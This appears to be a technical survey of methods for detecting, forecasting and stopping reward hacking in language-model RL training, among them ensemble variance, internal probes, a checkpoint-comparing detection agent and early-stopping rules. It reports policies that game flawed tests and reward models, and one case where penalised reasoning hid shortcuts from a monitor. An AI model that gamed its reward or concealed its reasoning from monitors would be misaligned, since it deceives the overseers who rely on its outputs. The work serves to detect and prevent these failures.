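Developers with several reward models can track how much the models' scores differ. This variance reflects only errors the models don't share, so it can reveal an answer that one model overrates but not one that they all overrate. The variance grew in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment, but policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues learned to write lists that every model rewarded. Low disagreement therefore can't show that a policy is sound. Disagreement may also be high only because the policy's answers are unfamiliar to the models.

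Monitoring with an ensemble takes much less compute than training on one, because the extra models, ideally with different pretraining, need to score only a sample of answers at each checkpoint. Coste and colleagues measured growing variance alongside overoptimization, but this doesn't show how much warning a developer would have had before the gold reward peaked.

A method that takes less compute estimates uncertainty from a single reward model by scoring each answer several times while randomly switching off part of the network. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) scored each answer four times this way and subtracted the uncertainty from the reward when training small policies. The reward rose while an AI judge's score fell in about 11% of cases, down from 14.5% without the penalty, but this difference could be due to chance. All four scores come from the same trained model, so they share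 any bias it learned thoroughly.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure for rubric-based training that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. For an answer y to a prompt x,

gap = [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)] / number of tokens in y

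The self-internalization gap measures how much the log-probability of the policy's rubric-guided answers changes when the rubric is removed, averaged over 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. It is normally negative because the answers become less likely without the rubric. An average of −0.30 means that each token is typically about 74% as probable. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. If the policy instead learns some other way to score well with a weak judge, the gap should stop closing.

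Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This sounds conclusive, but any two curves that rise early and then flatten will be strongly correlated. For example, suppose ten checkpoints have these scores:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 37 | 38 | 38 | 37.5 | 37 | 36.5 |
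| Proxy reward | 20 | 32 | 42 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 63 | 65 | 66.5 | 67.5 |

The correlation is 0.95, even though the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked.

The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every main run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap then levelled off or reversed, but nothing in the proxy reward indicated that training should stop. With the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, and the panel's score also peaked near the end.

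The medical experiment with the weak judge also covered three policy sizes:

| Policy size | Step with the highest panel score | Step with the gap closest to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 |
| 32B | 400 | 325 |

In the 32-billion-parameter run, stopping based on the gap would have ended training 75 steps before the final checkpoint, where the panel's score was highest. Across the three model sizes, the panel's score at the checkpoint selected using the gap was at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward.

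The gap could also shrink because the policy got worse at following the rubric, making its guided answers more like its unguided ones. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by having the panel grade guided answers from ten checkpoints in each weak-judge run. The guided answers scored between 75% and 83% in medicine and between 65% and 69% in science, far above the unguided answers at every checkpoint. Growth in answer length doesn't explain the results either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

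The measure is seriously limited because it tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, not how good the rubric is. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap was still closing at the end even though judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the starting policy, so a developer watching only the gap would have missed the decline.

The method also needs written criteria, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward model trained on comparisons. Each check takes 3,000 generated answers, and a developer can recognise a peak only after seeing later checkpoints. The evidence comes from six runs with related Qwen2.5 policies, one run per setting. In the two runs with the stronger judge, keeping the last checkpoint would have worked about as well.

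### Outliers inside a reward model

Some methods look for answers that produce unusual activations in a reward model. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model around an information bottleneck, a compact internal representation trained to carry little information irrelevant to people's preferences. They found that over-optimized answers usually lay far from the starting policy's answers in this representation.

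Their Cluster Separation Index measures this shift in three steps. A clustering algorithm first groups the current policy's answers by their position in the representation. For each cluster Cᵢ, the program then finds the distance dᵢ from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy. Finally, it multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds the results:

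CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

If 300 answers lie in clusters 0.5 units from the nearest original answer, the index is 300 × 0.5 = 150. If 30 of them move to a new cluster 12 units away, it rises to 270 × 0.5 + 30 × 12 = 495, so moving a tenth of the answers can more than triple the index. Because the index is a sum, doubling the number of answers also doubles it, so every check should use the same number of answers.

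In a run with an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time as the jump, and this pattern held across 16 datasets. A run trained on InfoRM had much lower index values throughout.

The researchers also propose stopping the run automatically if the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. This rule detects sudden changes better than gradual ones. In the example above, if earlier changes averaged 8, the jump of 345 would be about 43 times the average and would stop the run. But if the same 30 answers moved three at a time over ten checks, each change would be 34.5, which is at most 4.3 times the average of earlier changes, and the run would continue to the same end state.

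Miao and colleagues checked the index against visible outliers and GPT-4's judgements of individual answers, but not against the step at which a gold reward peaked. They told GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text. The results therefore provide little evidence about subtler faults, such as confident errors in a well-written answer.

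The index can monitor a policy trained on any reward model, but the developer must also train an InfoRM model to calculate it. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to over-optimized answers. The experiments used policies and reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that the index responds with some delay.

### Energy loss and probes inside the policy

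Measurements inside the policy avoid the need for a special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, studied how the size of the activations changes in the policy's final layer. They define energy loss as

‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where h_in and h_out are the activations entering and leaving the layer, and ‖h‖₁ adds up their absolute values. The activations (3, −1, 2), for example, have a size of 6. The measure is an average over all the tokens in an answer.

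Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on both dialogue and summarisation. It was especially high in answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward. Under certain conditions, higher energy loss provably lowers the maximum amount of information an answer can share with its prompt. This fits a common form of exploitation, where the policy gives a polished but generic reply that would suit many prompts.

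Energy loss normally rises during training, so a rise alone is not a warning sign. The paper's definition refers to an "excessive" increase but gives no number, so a developer would have to choose a threshold by comparing energy loss with a gold reward in earlier runs. It is therefore still unknown whether energy loss becomes excessive before or after the gold reward peaks.

The researchers also subtracted the change in energy loss from the reward. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama 3 policy better than one trained with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons and worse in 11%. This supports a link between energy loss and quality, but the benefit could also come from restraining the policy in general. The researchers interpret the penalty as a way to encourage entropy.

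Another approach is to test what the policy has learned about its scorer. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests with three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy a problem and a solution, then asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a solution might pass the tests without solving the problem. Two AI judges rated the replies from 0 to 5.

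In the main 14-billion-parameter model, its ratings for all three abilities rose before exploitation became frequent. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests' results, and finally at reasoning about exploits. Some checkpoints with high ratings but little visible exploitation later exploited the tests heavily. Certain directions in the policy's activations corresponded to these abilities, and removing them reduced exploitation while largely preserving coding ability.

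This may give earlier warning than counting exploits, but the warning could still come after quality starts to fall. The share of full tests passed peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, whereas exploitation rose mainly in the last sixty steps. The researchers counted a solution as an exploit only if it scored at least 80% on the training tests and under 10% on the full ones. In between, the policy wrote more solutions that passed the training tests but only some of the full ones, which this strict definition can miss.

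A high rating also shows that the policy can exploit the reward, even if it isn't currently doing so. When the researchers switched to a correct reward, exploitation fell but the ratings stayed high, and exploitation quickly returned once they restored the flawed tests. These experiments used test-based rewards, so they don't show whether a policy learns as much about a reward model trained on human preferences.

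A simpler activation monitor has worked on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that the monitor's estimates rose with the share of exploitation examples in the fine-tuning data. When those examples made up 5% of the data, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 against GPT-4o's judgements. But the models learned exploitation from prepared examples, which may leave clearer traces than exploits a policy discovers gradually through reinforcement learning.

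Training can also make an internal monitor useless. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested four monitors on the same 278 exploiting responses before and after training. When the training loss penalised a monitor's signal directly, each monitor flagged none of these responses by step 720 in all three of its runs. When the signal only adjusted the reward, two of the monitors still caught nearly all of the responses. This is probably because a loss penalty can change the activations directly, whereas a reward can change them only through the answers the policy samples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that even a signal used only for early stopping comes under some optimization pressure. At least one signal is therefore worth keeping out of both the loss and the reward.

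### Testing the scorer during the run

Evaluator stress tests check the scorer, so they don't depend on the policy looking abnormal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes them as controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training. They apply the matched-pair audit used before training to the current policy's answers. Suppose removing bold text and bullet points lowers the average score by 0.3 at the start of training and by 1.1 at step 300. If the content is unchanged, formatting accounts for more of the reward at step 300 than it did at the start.

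Making five edits to each of 300 answers requires 1,500 extra scores per checkpoint, plus the work of editing. The tests cover only the features that someone chooses to edit, but unlike a general statistic, a positive result identifies the flaw that needs correcting.

The published accuracy figures come from a different method, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), the first version of the stress-test paper. The method combines six detectors and was tested in 15 environments, which were video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. None involved a language model. Judged against expert labels for 2,156 episodes, it caught 81.7% of exploiting episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so they need the measure that an easily computed warning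 sign is supposed to replace.

### Why a good predictor can give mostly false alarms

A predictor's accuracy also depends on how common exploitation is. Abahana studied policies roughly the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Abahana compared answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and counted a case as exploitation when the proxy reward rose while the score from a Claude judge fell. Abahana then used a statistical model to try to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including reward, judge scores, KL distance, length, diversity, repetition and uncertainty.

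The predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a random case of exploitation above a random case without exploitation 82% of the time. Only 6.6% of cases were exploitation. At the chosen threshold, the predictor caught 78.9% of them, but only 16.7% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 180 alarms among 576 test cases, 30 of them true and 150 false, with 8 cases of exploitation missed.

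Let p be the share of cases that are exploitation, R the share of those that the predictor catches and F the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are correct = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

Here R is 0.789 and F is 150/538, or 0.279. With both held fixed, the same predictor gives very different results at different base rates:

| Share of cases that are exploitation | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms per true alarm |
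|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 41% | 1.4 |
| 6.6% | 17% | 5 |
| 1% | 3% | 35 |

A detector tested on equal numbers of exploiting and normal answers can look much more useful than it will be early in a run, when exploitation is rare.

Such a predictor can still save money on grading. Grading the 31% of cases it flagged would find 79% of the exploitation, compared with 31% for a random sample of the same size. Abahana recommends using it to choose which prompts and checkpoints need closer review, not to certify that a run is safe.

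The result may not carry over to a new run. The researcher split cases into training and test sets at random, so both contained the same prompts and training settings. About a quarter of the cases came from reference settings with no exploitation, and the predictor could gain accuracy just by recognising them.

The definition of exploitation also catches a lot of noise. Among the 448 cases in which both scores changed, all four combinations were about equally common:

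| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 100 | 127 |
| Proxy reward fell | 122 | 99 |

The 127 cases barely outnumber the 122 in which the scores moved apart in the other direction, which suggests that most were not real exploitation. A high previous judge score was the most important predictor, and a low previous proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise. Longer answers and more varied vocabulary raised the predicted risk about as much as a low proxy reward did, whereas higher KL distance and uncertainty lowered it.

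A better reason to look at individual prompts is that averages can hide failures. In 3 of the study's 12 settings, the reward rose while the judge's score fell on some individual prompts, but never on average. Noise probably explains part of this too, but some of the failures were real. In one case, a policy that had recommended TurboTax and H&R Block began recommending the invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its reward rose, while both judges' scores fell sharply. To find such cases, a developer can sort prompts by the change in proxy reward minus the change in gold reward, then read the answers at the top of the list.

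Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely over a run. If a signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, 24 independent checks have a 71% chance of producing at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers this to about 5% but delays detection by one check. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are often related, so the real chance of two consecutive false alarms would be higher. Measuring the gold reward and reading answers is therefore a more sensible response to a first alarm than stopping the run.

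### Evidence for each signal

| Signal | Extra cost | Timing relative to the gold peak | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | None | Rises before and after | Can't separate quality from unearned credit | Peaked at or near the end of all four main rubric runs |
| KL distance | None | Usually grows throughout | Small for some exploits, large for some harmless changes | Useful only for comparing similar runs |
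| Answer length | None | Often grows early | Also grows in healthier runs | Rubric and human-preference runs, mostly with 7B policies |
| Entropy | None | Unknown | Falls whether or not the scores are correct | No clear test as an alarm |
| Repetition | None | Usually late | Misses patterns shared between answers | Severe cases in rubric runs |
| Spread of rewards | None | Often small late in training | Can widen and then narrow as an exploit spreads | Observed, but not tested as an alarm |
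| Reward model disagreement | Several scores per sampled answer | Grew during overoptimization; lead time unknown | Misses shared errors | Ensemble experiments with a 1.4B policy |
| Self-internalization gap | 3,000 answers per check | Within 100 steps | Needs a rubric and misses what the rubric omits | Six runs with 7B to 32B policies |
| Cluster Separation Index | A special reward model and sampled answers | Not compared with a gold peak | Stopping rule misses gradual change | Models up to 7B, 16 datasets |
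| Energy loss | Very little | Rises throughout | No set threshold | Four models with 7B to 8B parameters |
| Questions about the scorer | Extra answers and two AI judges | Before frequent exploitation, but perhaps after the gold peak | Measures ability, not current behaviour | Coding models with test-based rewards |
| Stress tests | Edited answers and extra scores | Unknown | Cover only the edited features | Published accuracy figures come from other detectors |
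| Combined statistics | Judge scores at each checkpoint | Predicts one checkpoint ahead | Five false alarms for each true one | GPT-2-scale policies and 64 prompts |

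## Detecting and forecasting exploitation from the model's outputs

Developers can also look for exploitation by comparing the policy's answers from different points in training. Reading a few recent answers is rarely enough, because an answer that exploits the scorer often looks fine by itself. For example, a medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable, but if the share of answers with that ending rose from 5% at step 50 to 80% at step 150, for the same kinds of question, training would probably be rewarding it.

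People can recognise such a feature once they know what to look for, but discovering which feature to look for is harder. In an audit of CHERRL, the testbed that adds one known bias to an AI judge, five of the researchers labelled the rewarded feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from before, around and after the onset of exploitation. They had a definition of the feature but didn't know which training step each answer came from. On average, pairs of labellers agreed 85% of the time.

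### An agent that compares checkpoints

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives this task to an AI agent that searches the training log. For each answer, the agent sees the training step, the prompt, the rubric and the score used in training. It doesn't see the clean score or the added bonus, so it is in the same position as a developer without a gold reward. Its search has five steps:

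1. **Contrast checkpoints.** The agent samples answers from the beginning, middle and end of the log and looks for differences.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** It names a feature that training may be rewarding, such as a closing phrase.
3. **Count the feature.** It measures how common the feature is at widely spaced checkpoints, often by writing a short program.
4. **Narrow down the onset.** It finds the interval in which the feature becomes common and examines more checkpoints there.
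5. **Check high-scoring answers.** It tests whether the feature keeps appearing in answers that earn high rewards. It then reports an onset with evidence, or stops without an alert if no hypothesis holds up.

Seven checks, each halving the interval, narrow the onset to a five-step window in a 640-step log. The counts are noisy, though. If 20% of answers have the feature, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 12 and 28 that do.

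In one health run, the agent found the "feel free" closing, measured its spread, scanned the checkpoints around the rise and reported an onset at step 91, which matched the reference exactly. An exploratory version with a different language model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of another run. It detected the exploitation but dated its onset to step 631, when the exploit was already obvious, instead of the reference step of 116.

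### Accuracy on six runs

The researchers compared their agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with simpler monitors that judge one training step at a time. Each system searched the six CHERRL runs in which exploitation occurred. The costs are averages over four of those runs.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total error (steps) | Largest error (steps) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
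| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 82 | $0.05 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 84 | not reported |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 104 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 136 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 | 274 | 180 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 0 | 420 | 302 | $0.46 |
| One-step monitor | 3 | 217 in three runs | 146 | $0.003 |
| One-step monitor with scores | 3 | 300 in three runs | 188 | $0.003 |

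The best agent's errors in five of the runs add up to only 38 steps. The other 82 steps of error come from the slow-spreading format bias, for which the agent answered step 383, within the reference range of 301 to 443.

Claude Code did worse with the same Qwen model, so the search procedure probably accounts for some of the agent's lead. But more than half of Claude Code's error with that model came from a single run. The general agents' largest errors were early alarms. The Haiku version dated one onset 302 steps too early after detecting that answers were getting longer, and the Opus version was 180 steps early in the format run.

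The one-step monitors read three answers and the policy's written reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and kept no record of earlier steps. They missed the exploitation in all three health runs, perhaps because a reassuring closing looks natural in medical advice. Giving them the training scores didn't help. They also read only about a seventeenth as much text as the best agent, so these results don't show how much of the agent's advantage came from comparing checkpoints.

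An agent can date an exploit accurately and still misidentify it. In the health run that rewarded self-praise, the agent using Qwen3.5-397B was off by only one step in dating the exploit, but it described the exploit as a formatting template. The study scored the dates but not the descriptions. A developer could check a description with a matched-pair audit of the suspected feature.

### False alarms and late warnings

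The comparison does not measure false alarms in clean runs, because every run in it contained exploitation. A program that raised an alarm on every log would also have missed no exploitation. CHERRL produced two runs without exploitation, but the study reports no detector results for them.

Two clean runs would in any case be too few to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate. Even if the detector raised no alarm on either, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 10% at that level would take 29 clean logs without a false alarm. Developers could make some extra test logs by cutting exploited runs off well before exploitation begins, for example by using the first 400 steps of the two self-praise runs.

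The premature alarms about length and formatting suggest that the problem is real. However, CHERRL's ordinary judge may have its own biases, and a policy that exploited them would still count as clean, so some of the alarms may have been partly right.

The detectors also analyzed finished logs, where they could compare early answers with late ones full of the exploit. During a live run, the newest answers might contain only a few examples of it. The study doesn't measure how soon after an exploit starts the agent would raise an alarm. All six exploits also left visible traces, such as repeated phrases or a fixed structure. Subtle factual errors would be much harder to find by counting.

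### What a policy knows about its tests

Three other studies try to predict exploitation before it becomes common. All three use coding tasks scored by automated tests, where a second, more thorough set can show which answers exploited the first.

Beigi and colleagues forecast exploitation from the policy's answers to their questions about correctness, the test result and possible exploits. Their PRIME score is the share of a fixed set of exploiting solutions for which the AI judges rated the policy's answers to all three questions at least 4 out of 5.

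In the main run, the ability to judge correctness passed the study's threshold near step 27, the ability to predict acceptance near step 47, and the ability to reason about exploits near step 103. Sustained exploitation, defined as exploits in at least 25% of answers at two checks in a row, began near step 164. The combined PRIME score had reached 35% about 40 steps earlier.

The score also added information to the current exploitation rate. The next table groups 200 checkpoints by both measures and gives the exploitation rate 20 steps later:

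| Exploitation rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy with a high score but little visible exploitation therefore went on to exploit the tests more than a policy with a low score that already exploited them in 15–30% of its answers. But neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

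A PRIME score of 35% would have come about 24 steps too late for a developer who wanted to stop at the best checkpoint. The first two abilities appeared before the share of full tests passed peaked, but they are hard to use as warning signs because a policy also needs to judge correctness and understand what the tests require in order to write good code.

The score was more useful for showing what a policy might do if its reward changed. Near step 180, the researchers fixed two of the three flaws in copies of the policy's training environment. The policy shifted to exploiting whichever flaw remained, and its replies about that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before the exploitation increased. In another copy, the researchers trained the policy with a correct reward for 80 steps. Exploitation fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed above 70%. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained exploitation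 reappeared within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The method needs examples of exploits the developer already knows about, so it can show that a policy is learning about a known flaw but can't reveal an undiscovered one.

### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

If a policy produces an exploit once in a million answers, a developer who samples 10,000 answers will probably not see it. EleutherAI tried to estimate rates this low with importance sampling, which draws examples from a second model that produces the rare event more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

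Suppose a policy starts its reasoning with a certain opening one time in a million, and 30% of the answers that begin this way exploit the tests. A helper model writes the same opening 10% of the time. Among 1,000 openings from the helper, about 100 will be this one, and when the policy continues them, about 30 of its answers will exploit the tests. Each exploit gets a weight equal to the policy's probability of writing the opening divided by the helper's, which is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The estimated probability of an exploit that begins with this opening is therefore 30 × 0.00001/1,000, or 3 in 10 million, which is correct. The calculation will usually miss exploits that follow openings the helper rarely writes.

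EleutherAI made its helper by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. The copy's own reasoning then still resembled the original model's. The researchers used this method on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, while they trained it to exploit coding tests:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploitation rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
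| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low, so a run may be unsafe even if its estimate is tiny. Some later estimates were above 100%, which is impossible for a real rate.

The early estimates were too low because the helper's openings usually discussed the exploit, while most of the model's early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to produce bad code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploiting answers had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploiting answers. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would miss many of the earliest exploits.

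The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. The slope ranked all six types that did above the ten cases that didn't, for an AUC of 1.00. The AUC fell to 0.82 with reasoning from an unrelated helper model, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, with openings written by Claude.

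EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits. Within the exploit-trained model, the method only had to rank six types above two others, and a random ranking would do that one time in 28. The model learned from prepared examples through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in a reinforcement learning run.

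### Simulating a run before training

*SimHack* forecasts exploitation from runs with a smaller model, which take less compute. For each training prompt, its simulator tracks the probabilities that an answer will be correct, exploit the tests or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities. It also estimates from real runs how an exploit on one prompt makes exploits on other prompts more likely.

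The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used it to predict the onset of exploitation, the point when half of the sampled answers exploit the tests, in a 4-billion-parameter model. They made predictions for eight training set-ups, which differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt. To check the predictions, they trained the larger model 10 times with each set-up.

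| Forecast from | Average error in median onset | Correlation with the real order of onsets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The second row shows how much onset varies by chance, since even the median of five real runs poorly predicted the median of five more with identical settings. The simulator was more accurate partly because it averaged over 100 simulated runs for each set-up. Both errors were zero for one set-up, probably because its runs reached the end of training without an onset and were assigned the final step instead. Leaving out this set-up raises the simulator's average error to 12.9%.

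Stopping at the predicted median step is unsafe. If that median is step 200, about half of the runs should reach onset earlier, and exploitation is already common at onset. The study therefore also tested forecasts of the step by which 20% of runs reach onset. On a measure that penalises late forecasts more heavily, the simulator was only slightly better than five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% compared with 8.3%.

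The simulator is more useful for comparing training set-ups. The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and each larger run took about 49, so the method saves compute once it replaces three large runs. The researchers also used it to choose four new prompt orders. In real training with these orders, exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began.

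In these experiments, a policy that exploited the tests more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Starting with easy prompts, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because correct answers are rare on the hard prompts at the end and compete less with exploits. Sampling more answers per prompt could also lead to earlier onset, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

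### What may not carry over to learned rewards

The coding results show that forecasting is possible when developers know the flaw and can recognise every exploit. These methods could be less accurate when models are trained on human preferences or with an AI judge.

A secure set of tests gives a nearly exact gold reward, so a program can label thousands of answers as exploits or genuine solutions. *SimHack* depends on such labels from its small runs. With a learned reward, the labels would come from a gold judge that makes mistakes, and a simulator fitted to those labels could reproduce the mistakes.

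A coding exploit is also usually a distinct method that either passes the tests or doesn't, whereas an overrated essay may be a little too long, too confident and only partly wrong. In the rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a large share of new credit was already undeserved at the first check, so there was no period before exploitation from which to predict its onset. The forecasts may transfer better to a single countable habit, such as the self-praise in CHERRL.

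The PRIME questions need changing too, because a reward model scores answers instead of passing or failing them. A developer could show the policy pairs of answers on which the reward model and a gold judge disagree, and ask which answer the reward model would prefer. If the policy's predictions improved during training, it would be learning about the reward model's errors. This method would need testing before anyone relied on it, since a policy can exploit a scorer without being able to describe it.

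The small model must also find the same flaws as the large one. *SimHack* worked across a sevenfold difference in size, with the same prompts and known loopholes. A more capable policy might find an exploit that never appears in the small runs, and the simulator would have no category for it.

### Why a monitor's verdict is best kept out of the reward

A monitor that detects exploitation can also be used in training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when it flags an output. *CoT Monitoring*, a study of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, found that this can improve a model under light optimization. But the penalty becomes part of the proxy reward, so the model can learn to exploit the monitor's errors as it would any other scorer's.

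Ignoring false alarms,

share of answers flagged = share that exploit × share of exploits the monitor catches

Suppose 20% of answers exploit the reward and the monitor catches 90% of them, so it flags 18% of all answers. After training with a penalty for flagged answers, it flags only 6%. Exploitation may have fallen to 6.7%, or it may still be 20%, with the monitor now catching only 30% of it. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, and the monitor's record doesn't show which one occurred. If the monitor's verdict isn't used in the reward, this pressure to escape detection is absent, and a fall in flagged answers is better evidence that exploitation has fallen.

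Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental case of this effect. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes from that passage a 26% rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions during the run. The passage also reports that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the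 reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement while shortcuts became more common.

A penalty added for another purpose may also make the reasoning less reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to exploit their tasks while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve them. A monitor that reads reasoning therefore needs to be checked regularly against the answers and a gold reward, even when its verdict isn't used in the training reward. The monitor can still help choose which answers people read first, but people should also read a random sample of the answers it doesn't flag, because any exploitation it misses will be among those.

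## Stopping, constraining the policy or retraining the reward model

Once the gold reward has flattened or fallen, more training on the same reward is unlikely to improve the policy. The developer then has three main options:

| Response | What it takes | Advantage | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep an earlier checkpoint | Saved checkpoints and gold scores | No further training | Exploits learned before the peak |
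| Train again with a limit on the policy or the reward | Another run | No new labels | The reward model's errors, with less influence |
| Retrain the reward model | Fresh comparisons and another run | Can raise the peak itself | Errors that the labellers also make |

If the best checkpoint is good enough to use, stopping is the obvious choice. Constraining the policy makes sense when it improved at first and then collapsed quickly. Retraining takes the most resources, but it's the only one of the three that corrects the reward model.

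### Choosing where to stop

Gold scores should decide which checkpoint to keep, but a single fall may be noise. Suppose a judge grades the same 300 prompts every 50 steps, with the 2.5-point threshold calculated earlier:

| Step | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 27.5 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 |
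| Average with both neighbours | | 29.1 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 31.5 | |

A patience rule ends a run after a set number of checks without a new best score. With a patience of two, this run would end at step 250, and the developer would keep the checkpoint from step 150. With a patience of three, the run would continue past the dip because step 300 sets a new best, then end at step 500, after three checks below the score at step 350. The 150 steps after step 350 would use extra compute but wouldn't reduce quality, because the developer would still have the earlier checkpoints.

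Step 350 has the highest single score and step 400 the highest average, but the difference is well within the noise. If grading more prompts doesn't separate them, step 350 is the safer choice because the policy has had less time to learn exploits.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this decision for computing clusters shared by many customers. The program stops an RLHF run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs. It was tested in a simulator, where 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimized and the evaluation score in the others kept rising. Of the RLHF runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimizing. It caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs, because the simulated loss levelled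 off in both kinds of run.

The program saved 24.1% of the planned compute when it checked scores after every 5% of a run, 9.9% when it checked after every 15%, and only 0.7% when it checked after every 30%. These results cover time and compute but not false alarms, so some of the extra saving from frequent checks may have come from stopping healthy runs. Noise reduced the program's accuracy. The simulated falls in quality were between 0.10 and 0.30 on the evaluation scale. With noise of 0.05, the program stopped 7.2% of healthy runs. With noise of 0.12, it stopped 14.0% of healthy runs and missed 30.4% of the overoptimizing ones.

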